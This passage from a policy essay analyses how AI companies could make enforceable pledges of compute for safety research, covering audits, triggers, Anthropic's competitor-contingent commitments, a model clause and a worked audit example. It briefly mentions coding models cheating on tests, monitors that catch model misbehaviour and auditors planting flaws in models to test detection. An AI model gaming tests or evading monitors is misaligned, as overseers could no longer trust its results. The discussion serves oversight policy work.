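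The numerator needs a definition that outsiders can apply. Westover and Sheffield offer a useful standard, which is that reasonable experts should largely agree on how to label an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which would save an auditor from arguing over thousands of small jobs. This exemption should apply to whole projects, because a company could otherwise split a large project into exempt pieces. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if the labels prove too hard to judge, a cap could count even narrow safety research as capabilities work. A safety pledge could not use this fallback, because no research would be left to count toward the pledge.

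A second version also needs to count safety research separately from the monitors and classifiers that a company runs every day. Suppose a company promises 8% of its compute for "safety" and uses 4% for research and 4% for classifiers. If its classifiers later need 8%, it could end all its safety research and still keep the promise. Anthropic left classifiers out of its 6% figure, but OpenAI described its pledge in 2024 as covering safety across the whole company, which would allow classifiers to count.

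If the promised share is to rise over time, the trigger should combine compute with tested capability. Compute gives the earlier signal, and tests catch gains that compute misses. A trigger based on tests alone would often come late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind the tested models has already happened.

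Duties that grow in small steps are safer than duties triggered by a single threshold. The think tank IFP proposes that once AI has automated research beyond a set threshold, companies should face incentives to move compute and talent to other uses, such as serving customers and building applications. Whether those incentives apply would then depend on a single judgment, which can be very close. In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of 2 that its own threshold requires. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If each small rise in capability added a little to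 the company's duties, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly matter.

A spending floor also needs a results test, because a company can spend a lot and learn little. Anthropic's contest between its automated system and its bug bounty programme is the best model so far, but its goal was vague at first. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the February wording, in which Anthropic promised to report whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic published the count of 23 wins in 24 comparisons in October, along with the grade. A later version of the commitments should set the scoring rule at the same time as the goal.

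### Making the promise enforceable

Reporting dates set in advance would rule out a hand-picked week and make a late report visible.

The auditor needs access to the records and the right to publish. METR's review of Anthropic shows that a company can agree to both. Anthropic could redact non-public information from it, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published its disagreement about the threshold. A compute auditor would need the same rights, plus access to the job logs and bills.

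Outsiders need notice before the terms change. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each new version of its policy, which makes changes easy to find, but the policy allows a new version to take effect the day it appears. SB 53 allows a company to publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Without a notice period, a company about to miss a target could lower the target first.

When a company meets a threshold, it should also announce this in the same place it published the commitment. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

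Finally, the commitment has to state what happens after a breach. OpenAI's pledge had no remedy, so even proof of a shortfall would not have given safety researchers any more chips. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports of noncompliance, correct substantiated problems and tell the board promptly if they involve a material safety risk. It may also tell the public. A compute pledge can go further, because the company can make up missing GPU-hours later.

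The table separates features that some company or law already uses from those that exist only as proposals.

| Feature | In use by December 2026 | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Defined numerator, moving denominator | In Anthropic's July measurement | In a promised safety share |
| Trigger combining compute and tests | No current example among these cases | A share that rises with both |
| Research counted apart from safeguards | In Anthropic's July measurement | In a promised safety share |
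| Results test | Anthropic's contest with its bug bounty programme | A results test tied to a spending floor |
| Fixed reporting dates | Anthropic's Risk Reports, every three to six months | Regular compute reports |
| Auditor who can publish | METR's reviews of risk and research pace | Published audits of a safety share |
| Notice before a change | Publication by the effective date at Anthropic | A notice period of weeks or months |
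| Remedy | Fines under SB 53 for breaking a framework | Repayment in compute |

With embedded evaluators already at work at Anthropic, published audits could be the next of these features to appear.

### Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments

A company may accept all these features and still refuse a strict number because its competitors have not accepted one. Anthropic addresses this concern in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists three scenarios in which Anthropic has a duty because of what its competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

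If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, the company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. With a three-month lead, the duty to delay would therefore last about three months at most.

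The next scenario covers a race between careful companies. It applies when there is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and would delay its own work until it could do so.

The last scenario concerns individual safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to reach the same standard. It does not promise to delay anything while it catches up.

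None of this covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic fears most. The policy has a procedural check for that case, which requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic would then stay at the weaker protections, whereas the old policy would have kept the stronger ones in place.

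The November filing may have brought the scenario in which Anthropic is ahead closer. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner also notes that the filing doesn't say which future models the company has in mind or when it expects them. Clear evidence of a lead also looks unobtainable. ptd names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the strongest public model at the time of the Binance hack. To show that no competitor was close, Anthropic would need recent test results for competitors' unreleased models and some idea of their planned training runs. METR has tested internal models at four companies, but its pilot included no Chinese developer.

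Evidence that every competitor is careful would be even harder to collect. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it for all four. One company could keep the duty from ever applying by refusing outside review, whether or not its safeguards are good.

Safeguards are the most likely trigger. If an auditor reported how much OpenAI's monitors cost to run and that they caught far more misbehaviour than Anthropic's, Anthropic could compare both results and costs. A competitor's larger safety share would probably not be enough, because the appendix refers to measures that reduce risk, not to spending.

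Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Audited compute reports would supply some of that information, and a pledge could refer to them. For example, a company could promise 10% of its R&D compute to safety whatever others do, and 15% once auditors confirm that two of three named competitors have reached 15%. Naming the competitors and requiring only two would stop a single holdout from blocking the increase.

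Anthropic has sometimes done more than the appendix requires. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models on its own so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its position on pausing development is narrower. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would do so only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The appendix allows steps like the November pause but does not require the company to take or continue them.

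### A model clause

The following clause is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that the company puts it in its SB 53 framework.

1. In each quarter, the company will use at least 10% of its R&D compute for safety research. R&D compute means capabilities R&D plus safety research, in H100-equivalent GPU-hours, at conversion rates published before the quarter begins.
2. Work that also makes models more capable counts as capabilities R&D. Monitors and misuse classifiers count as neither, and the company reports them separately.
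3. The minimum rises by 2 percentage points, up to 25%, in the quarter after either the training compute of the company's largest model doubles or its best model gains 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the auditor's tests. Both counts then start again.
4. Twice a year, the auditor plants flaws in 20 models, leaves 10 others clean and publishes how well the safety team tells them apart. The company may rely on a detection method in a safety case only if the team used it to find at least 15 flaws with no more than one false alarm.
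5. The company reports within 30 days of the end of the quarter. An independent auditor with access to all logs, bills, code and staff publishes a finding within 60 days, with its margin of error and a note of any records it did not receive.
6. The company announces any change 90 days ahead, and no change applies to a quarter that has already begun.
7. The company adds any shortfall to its minimum for the first full quarter after the finding. If the shortfall exceeds the auditor's margin of error, it adds half as much again and starts no training run larger than its largest so far until it has made up the total.

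Starting at 10% would require a company in Anthropic's position to raise its safety share by about two thirds. If capability tests alone triggered the increases, seven steps would raise the minimum from 10% at 169 points to 24% at 204. The clause would require less than ptd's 25% at 205, because ptd's figure is a share of all compute. Finding 15 of 20 flaws would support a claim that the method detects more than half of such flaws.

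### Two quarters under the clause

A hypothetical company begins with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which gives it 216 million GPU-hours over a 90-day quarter. It uses 120 million of them for R&D. In the next quarter it has 120,000 chips.

| Million GPU-hours | First quarter, reported | First quarter, audited | Second quarter, reported | Second quarter, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 107 | 107.6 | 135 | 144 |
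| Safety research | 13 | 12.4 | 19 | 16 |
| All R&D | 120 | 120 | 154 | 160 |
| Safety share of R&D | 10.8% | 10.3% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Monitors and classifiers | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

In the first quarter, the auditor reads the code behind a sample of projects listed as safety research. One of them, which used 600,000 GPU-hours, produced training data that the company also used for its next product. The auditor counts the project as capabilities R&D, which lowers the safety share from 10.8% to 10.3%, but the company still complies.

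That quarter, the company's best model also scores 174 points on the auditor's tests, up from 169, which raises the minimum to 12%. The training compute of its largest model has grown by only 50%, so a trigger based on compute alone would have left the minimum at 10%.

In the second quarter, the company reports 12.3% and says it has complied. But the auditor finds that one safety project, which used 3 million GPU-hours to penalise a coding model for cheating on tests, also made the model better at programming. The project accounted for almost a sixth of the compute reported as safety research, so it was nearly certain to appear in the auditor's sample of 30. The auditor also compares the logs with cloud bills and finds 6 million GPU-hours of rented compute that the company used for capabilities R&D and never logged.

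After both corrections, safety research accounts for 16 million of the 160 million GPU-hours, or 10.0%. The minimum was 19.2 million, so the company is 3.2 million short. That is two percentage points of R&D compute, well outside the auditor's half-point margin of error. The company must use 4.8 million extra GPU-hours for safety research. At $2 each, those hours alone are worth $9.6 million, more than nine times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The company can't start a record-sized training run until it has used them.

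The same company would have passed under looser terms. If the clause had counted monitors and classifiers as safety work, the share would have been 18%. If it had fixed the total at the first quarter's R&D compute, the company would have needed only 14.4 million GPU-hours to reach 12%. Safety research grew by 29% between the quarters, but total R&D grew by 33%.

The public would see the corrected share, the minimum, the margin of error and a statement that the company had left rented compute out of its logs. It would also see that the safety team found 11 of the 20 planted flaws in the half-yearly test. That score would not breach the clause, but the company could not rely on the method in a safety case. The public would not see the number of chips or the subject of the coding project.

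### What the clause would cost

Precise terms can become outdated, as the 1% figure in Anthropic's first policy did, and Anthropic now considers fixed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid". A company might also have a quarter with few safety experiments worth running. Letting it carry forward a surplus would help, and the clause already leaves the choice of projects to the researchers. But if the company can also choose the amount, the total and the date after the fact, outsiders have nothing to check. Lifland describes a compromise in which the size of a limit changes with events, without rules set beforehand. This would handle surprises better, but nobody could say in advance what the company was required to do.

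Rules about compute also leave out much of what makes AI development safe. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit assessed risk instead, so that companies would benefit from choosing a safer method even if it used ten times as much compute. It acknowledges that such assessments are subjective and a hostile government could use them to punish a particular company, whereas a compute rule applies equally to every frontier developer. Compute is a cruder measure, but it is probably the better choice for a first enforceable promise.

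Disclosure can also help competitors move faster, which would defeat the purpose of a safety pledge. But secrecy makes a developer's claims harder to check. Zinner notes that the material missing from METR's October study included forecasts for future models, so readers could not judge for themselves whether Anthropic was right to say it had met its threshold. METR handled the redactions well by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a compute auditor could do the same.

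A required minimum share for safety gives a company a reason to relabel other research as safety research. Anthropic had little to gain by inflating its 6%, since it had not promised any particular share. If it had promised 10%, readers would have more reason to doubt a reported 10.1%. A strict definition and an auditor would reduce this problem, but would somewhat disadvantage projects that mix safety with other research.

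Without a guaranteed minimum, safety teams have to compete for chips every quarter, and Kahn's sources described the results of this at OpenAI. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals at relatively low cost. The relabelling problem is a good reason to start with a modest minimum, and to publish audited figures for a few quarters before any minimum applies. Auditors would then have a record of how the company labelled its projects before it had much reason to change the labels.
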